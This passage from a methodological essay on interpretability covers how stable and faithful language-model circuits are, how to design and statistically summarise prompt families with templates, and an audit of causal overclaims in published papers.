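Méloux and colleagues read this as a sign that reliable circuits are much harder to find in larger models. But on IOI, the Llama circuits' answers differ from the model's on about two thirds of prompts. The circuits had only seven edges when Méloux and colleagues compared settings using the same scoring method. Such circuits are too inaccurate to explain the task, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that work. Greater-than is a better example, because its circuits match the model on 79%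 of prompts and still overlap by only 0.33 to 0.42.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Only the circuit for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small passes, and it has a single edge in most settings, so its perfect score isn't very impressive. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small fails with 0.67, which is the score two 20-edge circuits would get if they shared 16 edges. Whether the other four matter depends on how much of the effect they carry, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core.

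### A less noisy score

Wu and colleagues reply that some of this instability comes from EAP-IG and that a better scoring rule reduces it. Their method, CEAP, moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in steps. At each step, it multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the output's sensitivity at that step. EAP-IG instead multiplies the total change by the average sensitivity.

The two rules differ when an activation changes by different amounts in different steps. In this example, adapted from their proof, edge A changes most in the second step, when the output doesn't respond to it:

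| | Change in each step | Sensitivity in each step | CEAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 5 × 2/3 = 3.3 |
| Edge B | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 9 × 1/3 = 3 |

Edge A actually moves the output by 2 and edge B moves it by 3. CEAP ranks them correctly, while EAP-IG ranks A first because it counts a change that had no effect. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when their effects simply add up, as contributions to the residual stream do. Later layers transform the stream nonlinearly, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the whole model.

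To test stability, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task and compared the resulting circuits. They used the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues and ran them on GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, but were not consistently more faithful.

The evidence for CEAP's stability comes from the experiment. The proof doesn't explain the gain, because a rule that ranks edges wrongly can make the same mistake on every sample and still produce perfectly stable circuits. CEAP keeps the cut-off, so edges with nearly equal scores can still replace one another in the circuit. Wu and colleagues compared samples separately for each template, so the improvement applies to new prompts with the same wording, but the differences between templates remain.

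### Extreme scores on single prompts

A circuit can be faithful on average and still score very badly on some prompts, as Miller and colleagues found for IOI. Wu and colleagues tested whether this happens because a circuit averaged over prompts suits only some of them. They found a separate circuit for each prompt, and the extreme scores persisted. On one subject-verb prompt in GPT-2 Small, a circuit with 31 edges had a faithfulness within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1, but a larger circuit for the same prompt missed the ideal by about 80.

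They trace most of the extreme values to division by a small number. Their faithfulness score is the circuit's change in output between the corrupted and clean prompts, divided by the full model's change. Take two invented prompts:

| | Full model's change | Circuit's change | Gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 21 |
| Second prompt | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.6 |

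The circuit misses by the same amount on both, but the first score looks much worse. In the real data, prompts where the model's change was small tended to have the worst faithfulness scores, even though the circuit generally missed by less on them.

Another part of the pattern arises because, when the model responds weakly to a prompt, the strongest edges contribute much less than usual, while the many minor edges contribute nearly as much. A circuit with a fixed number of edges therefore captures a smaller share of the total. Wu and colleagues call this selective contribution scaling and consider the resulting scores largely harmless.

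Whether they are harmless depends on the claim. If a circuit is supposed to account for the size of an effect, a gap of 0.2 is equally serious on both prompts. But when the response is weak, the model is often close to choosing the other answer, and a small gap can reverse the circuit's prediction, so a researcher who wants to explain the model's mistakes can't ignore such gaps.

The small denominators also affect how researchers should average faithfulness scores. The mean of the two scores above is 10.8, which is far from both. Wu and colleagues recommend dividing the circuit's total change across prompts by the model's total change, which prevents weak prompts from dominating. In the example, this gives (0.21 + 0.30) / (0.01 + 0.50) = 1. The circuit gets a perfect score despite being wrong by 0.20 on each prompt, because the two errors are in opposite directions and cancel. Researchers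 should therefore also report a second figure, such as the average size of the gap between the circuit's change and the model's.

### Changed settings and consensus circuits

An analysis can also be repeated on the same prompts with different analyst choices. Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of scoring method, aggregation and replacement value. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one setting gave a greater-than circuit with 28 edges and another gave one with 10. The two circuits shared only three edges but had similar errors, 0.19 and 0.20. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, three settings produced an identical circuit of 20 edges, with an error of 0.11. A fourth produced a circuit of five edges, only one of which was among the 20, and had a similar error of 0.10.

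Several circuits may explain the same behaviour, in which case no amount of data would single one out. Méloux and colleagues call this non-identifiability, and say that their results are consistent with it but don't prove it. Circuit error may also be too lenient to separate a good circuit from a poor one, since it measures only whether the answers match.

They also varied everything at once for greater-than in GPT-2 Small and obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, so the circuits disagree about which edges to take from a rather small pool. The edge from MLP layer 10 to the output appeared in 92% of circuits, and three others appeared in more than 80%. (A caption in the paper gives seven such edges, but its list of frequencies has four.)

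Changing the corruption changes D and therefore μ(e). When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts with random noise of nine different strengths, GPT-2 Small's circuits changed with the strength. Two different circuits found with weak and strong noise can both be correct, because each strength has its own μ(e).

One response to all this is to keep only the edges that survive every reasonable setting. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, applies this idea to attribution graphs, using Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The method builds one graph for a prompt, prunes it with B different settings, and gives each edge a stability score:

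s(e) = (number of settings that keep e) / B

Edges with a score of 1 form the consensus circuit. For "The capital of France is" and 19 other short prompts, Parekh used three settings. Each keeps enough nodes and edges to account for a chosen share of the influence on the output. On one prompt, the results were:

| Share kept (nodes, edges) | Edges | Influence retained |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 95% | 625 | 0.78 |
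| 80%, 98% | 6,917 | 0.88 |
| 90%, 99% | 25,478 | 0.93 |
| Consensus | 625 | 0.78 |

Parekh emphasises that the consensus is about 40 times smaller than the union of the three graphs, but it is identical to the smallest graph, because it can contain only that graph's edges and has exactly as many. A researcher who had used only the first setting would have obtained the same circuit. With 25 settings, the consensus shrank to 180 edges, fewer than the 625 of the first setting, so combining the settings did remove edges. The result still depends on the range of settings, because adding a stricter one can remove edges from the consensus but not add any.

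Parekh also tested whether the consensus matters to the original model, by erasing a random half of the model's activations and then restoring those at positions in the consensus. On 17 of 20 prompts, this helped more than restoring comparable positions outside the consensus. When Parekh replaced the activations with ones from another prompt instead of erasing them, the consensus positions did better on only 13 of 20, which could easily be chance. The test restores everything at a position, so it can't confirm individual edges. Each prompt also has its own consensus, so an edge with a score of 1 doesn't depend on the pruning settings tried but may still be absent from another prompt's graph.

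### Prompts outside the sampling rule

Resampling tests whether a result would recur with new prompts drawn by the same rule, but not whether that rule covers the prompts the claim is about. In the notation above, more data brings Ŝ(e) closer to μ(e), but μ(e) is still an average over the D that the researcher chose.

Suppose a study of subject-verb agreement uses 1,000 sentences like "The senators like to watch television shows and". All 100 bootstrap datasets will consist of such sentences, so the circuits may well agree almost perfectly, but the bootstrap can't show whether they work on other kinds of sentence. When Wu and colleagues ran the circuit for that sentence on "The teachers the parent", it gave the wrong form of the verb a probability 0.22 higher than the right form. GPT-2 Small gives the right form a probability 0.12 higher.

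Mixing templates in the dataset doesn't solve the problem either. Each bootstrap dataset will contain the templates in roughly the original proportions, so a circuit that combines several mechanisms can recur as reliably as a circuit for a single mechanism. Paraphrasing extends the rule only to the paraphrases that someone wrote.

### Stability across subtasks

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Alan Sun divides a task into subtasks and asks whether the model uses its edges in the same way on all of them. The method has no cut-off. Every edge keeps its score, which is the average change in performance when that edge is ablated on a subtask. To compare two subtasks, Sun ranks all edges by score and calculates the rank correlation K, which is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. A model is ε-circuit stable if

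E[K(c_s, c_s′)] > ε

for every division of the task under consideration. Here c_s and c_s′ are the edge scores on two subtasks, drawn at random in proportion to how common they are. Stability in this sense is a property of a model on a task, whereas Méloux and colleagues measure the stability of an estimate.

Sun's main example is addition in Gemma-2-2B. Each of the two numbers has one to eight digits, which gives 64 subtasks. Grouping subtasks whose correlation is at least 0.6 produces about five clusters. For example, one contains sums whose numbers have the same length, and sums with a longer first number are separate from those with a longer second number. A threshold of 0.4 produces a single cluster, and a threshold close to 1 leaves every subtask on its own, so the number of clusters depends partly on the threshold.

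Gemma generally adds more accurately when the longer number comes first, and swapping the lengths changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases. Sun takes the different circuits as a sign that the model hasn't fully learned that addition is commutative. The association between circuits and accuracy is suggestive, but it comes from one model. The rank correlation also counts all of Gemma's roughly 79,000 edges equally, so it mostly reflects the order of edges outside the top 200, which Sun uses to build example circuits.

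The second example, logical expressions in the small model phi-1.5, complicates the link between stability and generalisation. In expressions that contain only "not", brackets make no difference to the answer, but the model used its edges differently when brackets were present, and its performance dropped by 40%. Brackets can change the answer when the expression contains "and" or "or", so Sun expects a good model to use different circuits there. The circuits did differ, and performance was steadier. Sun accepts that more stability is not always better, since different circuits count as a failure in the first case but a success in the second. A researcher therefore has to know beforehand which subtasks ought to share a procedure, and can't predict from a stability score alone whether a model will generalise.

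A third task, judging whether sentences about sports are plausible, had no obvious subtasks, so Sun divided the dataset into five random groups. Asking Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to reason step by step improved their accuracy and made the edge scores more similar between groups. Because the groups were random, this version of the test measures sampling variation, as Sun acknowledges. The models might still handle a sentence about football differently from one about tennis.

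## Building a prompt family and summarising it

A researcher who wants to know whether wording or topic changes a circuit has to build those differences into the prompts, and can't rely on random groups like Sun's. It is best to do this before tracing any circuits, because a researcher who has seen the circuits may unintentionally keep the prompts that gave convenient results.

### The procedure

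1. State the target population, meaning the sentences and the model that the eventual claim will cover.
2. List the factors that could change how the model does the task. The usual candidates are wording, order, length, the position of the key words, token frequency and domain.
3. Cross the factors, so that every level of one occurs with every level of the others. If all the long prompts also contain rare words, nobody can tell afterwards which of the two changed the circuit.
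4. Write the inclusion rules before looking at the model's internals.
5. Add matched negatives, which are prompts that look like members of the family but don't call for the behaviour.
6. Set aside whole templates for testing. New names in a familiar template test only the slot fillers.
7. Run the model on every prompt and record which ones it gets wrong.

Step 4 guards against choosing templates that favour the expected result, a problem psychologists know well. Experimenters often choose their items from a larger pool, and *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* includes this among the flexible choices that can make even an impossible result statistically significant. A researcher with 40 candidate templates has the same flexibility. If they keep only the "clean" templates, and "clean" gradually comes to mean that the traced circuit looks familiar, the family will confirm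 the circuit whatever the model does.

*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) shows the value of negatives. Friedman and Song edited one fact in the weights of Gemma-2-2B, such as the city of the Eiffel Tower, and compared the attribution graphs for the same prompt before and after to find features related to the fact. Without negatives, 94% of the features in the edited model's graph counted as newly appeared across 500 edits. The negatives were prompts about other subjects, whose facts the edit should not have changed. Friedman and Song measured how much activations changed on these prompts. When they kept only features that changed more than the 99th percentile of those changes, 14% of the graph remained.

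### Indirect objects from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to make a claim about indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small. The target population might be English sentences that introduce two people by first name, repeat one name as the subject, and leave the other as the only sensible next word. This population excludes pronouns, groups of three people and labels such as "Person X", so the claim can't cover them.

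Nearly all of Wang and colleagues' templates end with someone giving an object, so the type of action deserves to be a factor. A possible design is:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Action | Giving, saying, sending, selling, lending, showing |
| Wording | Four templates for each action |
| Name order | ABBA, BABA |
| Extra words | None, at the start, in the middle |
| Name frequency | Common, rare |

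Extra words at the start ("It was a cold morning. When Mary and John…") move every name later but leave the distances between them unchanged. Extra words in the middle ("…went to the store, which had just opened, John gave…") increase the distance between the two mentions of "John". If both additions have the same number of tokens, the researcher can separate the effect of distance from the effect of length.

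Each of the 24 templates comes in 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 versions. Each version is filled with three randomly drawn pairs of names, which gives 36 prompts per template and 864 in the family.

The inclusion rules could require that both names are single tokens, that neither is also an ordinary word (which rules out "Mark" and "Grace"), and that three readers independently supply the same missing name. The rules should not depend on whether GPT-2 Small gets a prompt right.

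Every template also needs negative examples. "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave an apple to" has no repeated name, and either of the first two names fits. "When Mary and John went to the store, John bought an apple. The person who paid was" repeats a name, but the repeated name is the answer. If the heads that suppress "John" in the original sentence also suppress it here, the researcher should describe them as responding to repetition regardless of grammar.

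For the test set, the researcher picks one action at random, say showing, and sets aside all four of its templates, plus one random template from each of the other five actions. That leaves 15 templates (540 prompts) for finding the circuit and nine (324 prompts) for testing it. Five of the test templates are new wordings of familiar actions, and the other four are for a new action.

Next, the researcher runs the model on all 864 prompts. It might answer 95% of the giving prompts correctly but only 60% of the selling prompts. Searching for a circuit using only correct answers would then leave out 40% of the selling prompts, and readers need to know this. The main analysis can include the errors, since a logit difference can be negative, and a second analysis can use only the correct answers.

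The researcher looks for a circuit only at this stage, using the 540 prompts, and then runs it unchanged on the other 324. If it scores 0.9 on new wordings of the five familiar actions but 0.4 on showing, the new action, the claim should cover only the familiar five. A score of 0.9 on showing would be encouraging, but success on one new action is little evidence that the circuit would work on another.

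### Why templates are often the effective sample

The 864 prompts are not 864 independent pieces of evidence. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument about experiments on language in 1973. Researchers who wanted to know whether people read one kind of word faster than another tested a sample of people on a list of words. Their statistics treated the people as a random sample but the words as fixed, as if no other words were of interest, yet they drew conclusions about words in general. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Words differ from one another, just as people do, so a statistical test has to allow for both kinds of variation if the conclusion is about people and words in general.

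In simulations for *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found that tests treating only the people or only the words as random can, in extreme cases, produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended. A test with a nominal error rate of 5% would then be wrong at least half the time when there was no effect. The same mistake occurs in brain imaging. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* observes that most researchers would distrust a comparison of five people with five others, yet many are happy to compare similarly small sets of stimuli.

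In a prompt family, templates take the place of Clark's words. All 36 prompts from one template share its wording, so any quirk of the wording affects all of them. Let s_T² be the variance between templates' true averages and s_W² the variance between prompts within a template. With T templates and n prompts from each, the variance of the overall mean is

Var(mean) = s_T² / T + s_W² / (Tn)

More prompts per template reduce only the second term. Take 300 prompts, with invented variances of s_T² = 0.04 and s_W² = 0.06:

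| Templates × prompts from each | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 × 300 | 0.200 |
| 10 × 30 | 0.065 |
| 30 × 10 | 0.039 |
| 300 × 1 | 0.018 |

For 10 templates with 30 prompts each, the standard error is √(0.04/10 + 0.06/300) = √0.0042 = 0.065. Ignoring the templates and dividing the total variance of 0.10 by 300 would give √(0.10/300) = 0.018, which is correct only if every prompt has its own template. The 300 prompts give about the same precision as 24 independent ones (0.10 / 0.0042). Even with unlimited prompts from the same ten templates, the standard error would only fall to 0.063.

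A study with one template is in the worst position because its data can't show how much scores vary between templates. The apparent standard error, which reflects only variation within the template, is √(0.06/300) = 0.014, but the true standard error for the population of templates is 0.2.

The researcher can average the scores within each template and treat the T averages as the data. Their standard deviation divided by √T is the standard error. With ten templates, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.26 standard errors either side of the mean, which here is 0.15. If the templates have different numbers of prompts, a linear mixed model can estimate both variances from the individual scores. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* explains for psychologists how to include stimuli in such a model.

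The number of templates isn't always the effective sample size, though. If s_T² were only 0.001, 10 templates with 30 prompts each would give a standard error of 0.017, close to the naive 0.014. Comparisons within templates can also need fewer templates. If a researcher compares ABBA with BABA by calculating the difference within each template, any effect of the wording that is the same in both orders cancels out. The number of templates needed then depends on how much the difference varies between them. Name order itself doesn't need to be treated as a sample, because it has only two levels and the study includes both.

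The formula also assumes that the templates are a random sample from the target population, which is rarely true. In *The generalizability crisis* (2020), Yarkoni argues that a verbal claim and its statistical test must refer to roughly the same set of possible observations, and that much of psychology does not meet this condition. If one person writes all 24 IOI templates, the standard error describes sentences that this person might have written under the same rules. The researcher can either broaden the sample, for example with sentences from ordinary text or templates written by several people, or narrow the claim. A more complicated statistical model of the same 24 templates will not justify the broader claim. It will not justify claims about other language models either, since a study of GPT-2 Small includes only one model.

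### Averages, thresholds and the worst template

Suppose a circuit has these faithfulness scores on ten templates: 0.96, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87, 0.35 and 0.15.

| Summary | Value | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.78 | No template scores close to 0.78 |
| Median | 0.90 | Two templates fail |
| Worst template | 0.15 | Eight templates work well |
| Share of templates at 0.8 or above | 80% | How badly the other two fail |

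For a family of ten templates, the simplest option is to report all ten scores. For larger families, the mean and the worst score together are more useful than either alone, but a study with 50 templates will usually report a lower minimum than a study with five, even if the circuits are equally good. A new template can also score below the reported minimum. If the templates are a random sample, an eleventh has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring below the first ten.

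A threshold makes the results easy to understand, but the researcher should choose it in advance, because raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 in this example cuts the share above it from 80% to 50%. The share of individual prompts above a threshold also shows variation within templates, since a template that averages 0.87 may still contain failures. For single prompts, counting how often the circuit and the model give the same answer is safer than measuring faithfulness, which becomes unstable when the model's own effect is small.

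The choice of summary can also change which components seem important. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) studied this with SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among a model's inputs. In a model that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000, capital gains had a mean absolute score of 0.73 and weekly working hours had 0.43. Yet capital gains were among the three most influential inputs for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours. Capital gains have a very large effect on a minority, which raises their average. The paper's models used tables of data, so the results don't concern circuits, but anyone who averages the effects of heads or edges over prompts faces the same choice.

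Okeson and colleagues also showed seven machine-learning developers several rankings for the same model. The developers became less certain about what the model had learned, as intended, but worried about how long it would take to compare rankings in their own work.

### Ratios and signs

Faithfulness over a prompt family can be computed as a ratio of means or a mean of ratios, and the two can differ widely. Suppose the full model's effect is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's effects are 3.6 and 0.4. The ratio of means is (3.6 + 0.4) / (4.0 + 0.1) = 0.98, which would make the circuit almost perfect. The individual ratios are 0.9 and 4.0, so their mean is 2.45, which would make the circuit far too strong.

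Wu and colleagues' advice to use the ratio of means applies here, as does the caution that errors in opposite directions (−0.4 and +0.3) can cancel.

Cancellation can also hide a component. If a head raises the logit difference by 0.5 on every ABBA prompt and lowers it by 0.5 on every BABA prompt, its mean effect over a balanced family is zero. A method that selects components by their average effect will leave this head out of the circuit, even though it affects the logit difference on every prompt.

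Averaging absolute values prevents the cancellation but counts noise as an effect. If a head's measured effect is pure noise around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, its mean absolute effect is about 0.4. A separate signed average for each name order would reveal the head whose effects cancelled without inflating the effect of the noisy one. This works only if name order was among the factors in the design, which is another reason to list many factors.

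### Summarising circuits instead of scores

A study that traces a circuit for each template has to summarise sets of edges as well as numbers. It can report a representative circuit, as Franco and colleagues do, along with that circuit's average distance from the others.

The alternatives are a union, which keeps every edge found in any circuit, and a consensus, which keeps only edges found in all of them. As the number of templates grows, the consensus loses edges that occur in most circuits, and the union gains edges that occur in very few. If edges occur independently from one circuit to the next, an edge that occurs in 90% of circuits has a 35% chance of being in a consensus of ten, but only a 4% chance of being in a consensus of 30. An edge that occurs in 10% of circuits has a 96% chance of being in a union of 30.

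The percentage of templates in which each edge occurs avoids this problem because it doesn't systematically rise or fall with the size of the family. A researcher can then keep all edges above, say, 80% and run them as a circuit on the held-out templates. This test is essential because a set of common edges may not perform the task alone, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found with their universal core.

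### Breadth and peak

Friedman and Song have a way of summarising features over several phrasings that separates how widely a feature matters from how strongly. They first reduce each phrasing to one score per feature by adding up its scores at all token positions, then divide by that phrasing's median. They combine a feature's scores Φ(p) on m phrasings with a power mean:

pooled score = ((1/m) Σ Φ(p)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

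With ρ = 1, this is the ordinary mean. Friedman and Song use ρ = 1/2 for a score they call breadth and ρ = 2 for one they call peak. Here are two invented features on four phrasings:

| Feature | Scores | Ordinary mean | Breadth (ρ = 1/2) | Peak (ρ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |

The ordinary mean can't distinguish a feature that contributes a little to every phrasing (A) from one that contributes a lot to a single phrasing (B). A researcher who wants to describe the family would start with breadth, which ranks A first. One looking for unusual phrasings would start with peak, which ranks B first.

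Before pooling, Friedman and Song discard any feature whose activation increases on some phrasings and decreases on others. This would remove a feature that behaves like the head that helps on ABBA and hurts on BABA. Like a consensus, the rule becomes stricter as phrasings are added. If noise flips the sign of a feature's change on 5% of phrasings, the feature has only about a 36% chance of being kept when 20 phrasings are used.

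A feature with high breadth may also be irrelevant. Friedman and Song ranked the features that changed most in 25 edits, using one prompt for each. One feature was near the top in 12 unrelated edits and had no recognisable meaning, so it probably responds to the editing procedure. Such a feature could score highly on breadth, since every phrasing runs through the same edited model. Another feature recurred only in the edits about French facts, as it should. Comparing edits distinguished these two features, but pooling over phrasings of one fact could not have. Friedman and Song released the pooling tool without evaluating it, so it is unknown whether features with high breadth affect the model's output more reliably than others.

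### Grouping features with probe prompts

A family of prompts can also help to label the features in a single graph. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) do this for Gemma-2-2B:

1. Make an attribution graph for a seed prompt, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is".
2. Have a language model write four or five probe prompts about the concepts involved, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin".
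3. Record where each feature is most active in each probe.
4. Assign the feature a role with fixed rules. If it peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes, for example, it is a detector for that word.
5. Merge features that have the same role and name into a supernode.

The rules label one feature as making the model say "capital" because, in the probes, it peaks on "is", "the" and "as", always just before "capital". Nobody could have inferred this from the Dallas seed prompt alone, where the feature peaks on "is" and looks like a detector for that word.

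Birardi and Paulo test the groups with entity swaps. They suppress the Indiana supernodes and amplify the Minnesota ones to turn an Indiana prompt into a Minnesota one. A swap succeeds if the model's continuation contains the first token of the new answer. With Texas as the target and the other 49 states as sources, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and a hand-made set for 38. Random features succeeded for none, and the features with the most influence in the graph succeeded for at most six.

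They then ran swaps between all pairs of states and in three other domains. Each swap has seven variants, because the researcher can alter the supernodes for the input (the city), the intermediate step (the state), the answer (the capital) or any combination. The headline figures count a pair as a hit if any of the seven works:

| Domain | Any of seven variants | Best fixed variant | All three kinds at once | Random features |
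|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 43.6% | 31.5% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 34.1% | 23.5% | 7.6% |
| First names of painters | 18.9% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 1.1% |

The first and last columns also include a search for the best strength of intervention. The search adds only three percentage points to the state-capital result, so most of the gap between 72.8% and 43.6% comes from choosing the variant separately for each pair. Even the "best fixed variant" was selected from seven using the same pairs on which it was scored. Choosing the variant on some entities and testing it on others would give a better estimate.

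The supernodes still do far better than random features in the first three domains, and luck can't plausibly explain that. The evidence is less convincing for painters, the fourth domain. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, the conference abstract of the same work, nevertheless claims that the supernodes have the predicted effect in all four domains.

The 2,450 pairs of states also have an effective sample size closer to 50, because they reuse the same 50 states. Each state is the target of 49 swaps, and the results of those swaps are correlated because some states, such as Nevada and Maine, hardly ever work as targets. All the pairs use the same wording, so the sample size for wordings is one.

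Birardi and Paulo developed their method on state capitals and applied it unchanged to the other domains, which served as a form of held-out test. Their probes are all variations on the seed's concepts. They suggest adding near misses, which differ from the seed in one respect the model might confuse. These would serve as the matched negatives in step 5 of the procedure for building a family.

### Clustering and testing on the same prompts

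Birardi and Paulo group features by their activations and test the groups by intervening, so the grouping doesn't guarantee the result. When a study groups prompts by their circuits, finding that circuits within a group are more alike isn't evidence that the groups are meaningful, because the clustering algorithm put similar circuits together.

Splitting prompts by their scores can make one population look like two. If 100 prompts have random scores from a single normal distribution and are split at the median, the averages of the two halves will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. An ordinary t-test comparing the halves will give a value of about 13, where 2 is usually enough for significance.

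The remedy is to form the clusters on some templates and test them on others. The researcher first describes each cluster with a rule that can be applied without tracing circuits, such as "BABA prompts" or "prompts with a clause between the names". The researcher then uses the rules to assign the held-out prompts to clusters before tracing their circuits or running transfer tests. If no such rule exists, the researcher can trace a new prompt's circuit and assign the prompt to the cluster with the most similar representative circuit, but must then test something that the assignment didn't use, such as the effect of an intervention.

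### When a summary hides what one prompt shows

An averaged circuit can combine parts that the model uses on different prompts, as the mixed circuit for arithmetic and entity binding did. A graph of a single prompt would show only the parts the model uses on that prompt.

Reading single prompts can also show that a score measures the wrong thing. One of Birardi and Paulo's swaps, from a painting by Georges Seurat to one by Claude Monet, counts as a hit, but the probability of "Claude" never rises above about 6% and "Georges" remains more likely. A swap from Vermont to Kansas counts as a miss because the model names Hutchinson, which is in Kansas but isn't its capital, even though the intervention did change the state. Some correct answers also count as misses because the model wrote "St. Paul" instead of "Saint Paul".

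A study of a prompt family should include a few fully traced prompts, chosen by a rule the researcher fixes in advance. A reasonable selection would be the prompt with the median score, the one with the worst score and one drawn at random. If the worst-scoring prompt has an ambiguous answer, the problem may lie in the rules for including prompts rather than in the circuit.

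## Audits of published claims, and what a report should contain

A researcher can build a good prompt family and still describe the results too strongly. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) audited 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing the wording of each claim with what the method can establish. In roughly half of the cases, a reader could take the wording as a stronger causal claim than the method supports.

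### Three kinds of causal claim

The audit uses a scale called Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs. Joshi and colleagues explain it with the example of a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions |
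| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful prompt. Would a certain change have made it refuse? | The change would have caused refusal on this prompt |

With h for the activations and y for refusal, the first question is whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). The second is whether p(y | do(h := h̃)) differs from p(y), where "do" means the researcher sets the activations to a chosen value h̃.

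Evidence for a weaker claim, such as that activations predict refusal, doesn't support a stronger one, such as that they cause it. Suppose an early layer detects that a request is harmful and sends this information separately to the layer under study and to the layers that produce the refusal. The activations in the layer under study will predict refusal very well, but changing them won't affect whether the model refuses.

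The counterfactual question is easier to answer for a language model than for a person, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, while a doctor can't go back and treat the same patient differently. Joshi and colleagues still consider most counterfactual claims hard to verify, because the answer depends on what else the researcher holds fixed. They also classify claims of necessity and uniqueness as counterfactual, along with statements that a component "encodes" or "computes" something.

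### What the audit found

The gap score is the rung of the claim minus the rung of the method, or zero if the method's rung is higher. A linear probe provides evidence of association, so a paper that uses one to conclude that a model "encodes" subject-verb agreement has a gap of two. Activation patching is an intervention, so calling its result "the circuit" gives a gap of one, because "the" implies that no other circuit would suffice.

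| Gap | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 46.5% |
| One rung | 76 | 41.1% |
| Two rungs | 23 | 12.4% |

The remaining claim came from a conceptual analysis and had no method to rate. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of gaps, 64% across 16 papers, and applied papers had the lowest, 35% across seven. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the text, so lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording.

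All the raters were language models. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main ratings under human supervision, and seven models, including Opus 4.5 again, then rated every claim with a fixed prompt. The share of claims rated as having a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. For Opus 4.5, it was 41.9% with the fixed prompt and 53.5% in the supervised session. The seven rates average 51%, so "roughly half" is a fair summary of the ratings, but the models often disagreed about which claims had a gap. Their agreement on the rung of a claim was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), below the target of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The human check against the original papers covered 43 claims, of which 84% needed no correction.

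Some of the gaps also reflect conventional wording. The raters scored "may encode" the same as "encodes", and if a paper used the phrase "the circuit", they gave no credit for a statement elsewhere in it that other circuits might exist. When Joshi and colleagues removed the 12 gaps that rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb, the rate fell from 53.5% to 47.0%.

The vocabulary is unsettled even in their own materials. The raters' codebook puts "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but the checklist for authors puts "X encodes Y" on the association rung. An author who followed the checklist could use "encodes" for a probing result and still get the largest possible gap in the audit.

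Joshi and colleagues chose the 50 papers to cover the main types of method, so the papers aren't a random sample either, and the 95% confidence interval of 44% to 63% doesn't extend to the field as a whole. They calculated the interval by resampling whole papers, because claims from the same paper tend to resemble each other, as do prompts from the same template.

Joshi and colleagues blame the gaps on a lack of shared terminology and say the rate is not evidence of unreliable findings. One paper used to calibrate the ratings contains the claim that an algorithm was fully reverse-engineered. That claim is too strong under the raters' guidelines, but several groups have replicated the paper's results. The audit is therefore best read as a measure of how easily a reader could be misled.

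### Causal overclaims and overclaims of scope

The ladder concerns the type of causal claim, not the range of prompts or models it covers. A counterfactual claim is on the highest rung but can concern a single prompt. There are therefore two different ways to overclaim:

| Evidence | Wording | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads a noun's number from layer 6 on 30 templates | "Layer 6 controls verb agreement on these templates" | Causal |
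| Patching one head changes the answer to the Mary and John sentence | "This head affects indirect object identification in language models" | Scope |
| A probe reads a noun's number from layer 6 on one template | "Layer 6 controls verb agreement in language models" | Both |

The remedies also differ, because testing a probe on a thousand more templates still shows only an association, and a more careful intervention on the Mary and John sentence gives evidence about that sentence alone.

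Joshi and colleagues list generalisation beyond the tested prompts among the common problems, but the gap score doesn't measure it. If researchers ablate some heads on one sentence and write "ablating these heads degrades performance", both the method and the claim are interventional, so the gap is zero. We therefore can't use the audit to estimate how often papers overstate the scope of their results, which is the main risk with hand-picked prompts.

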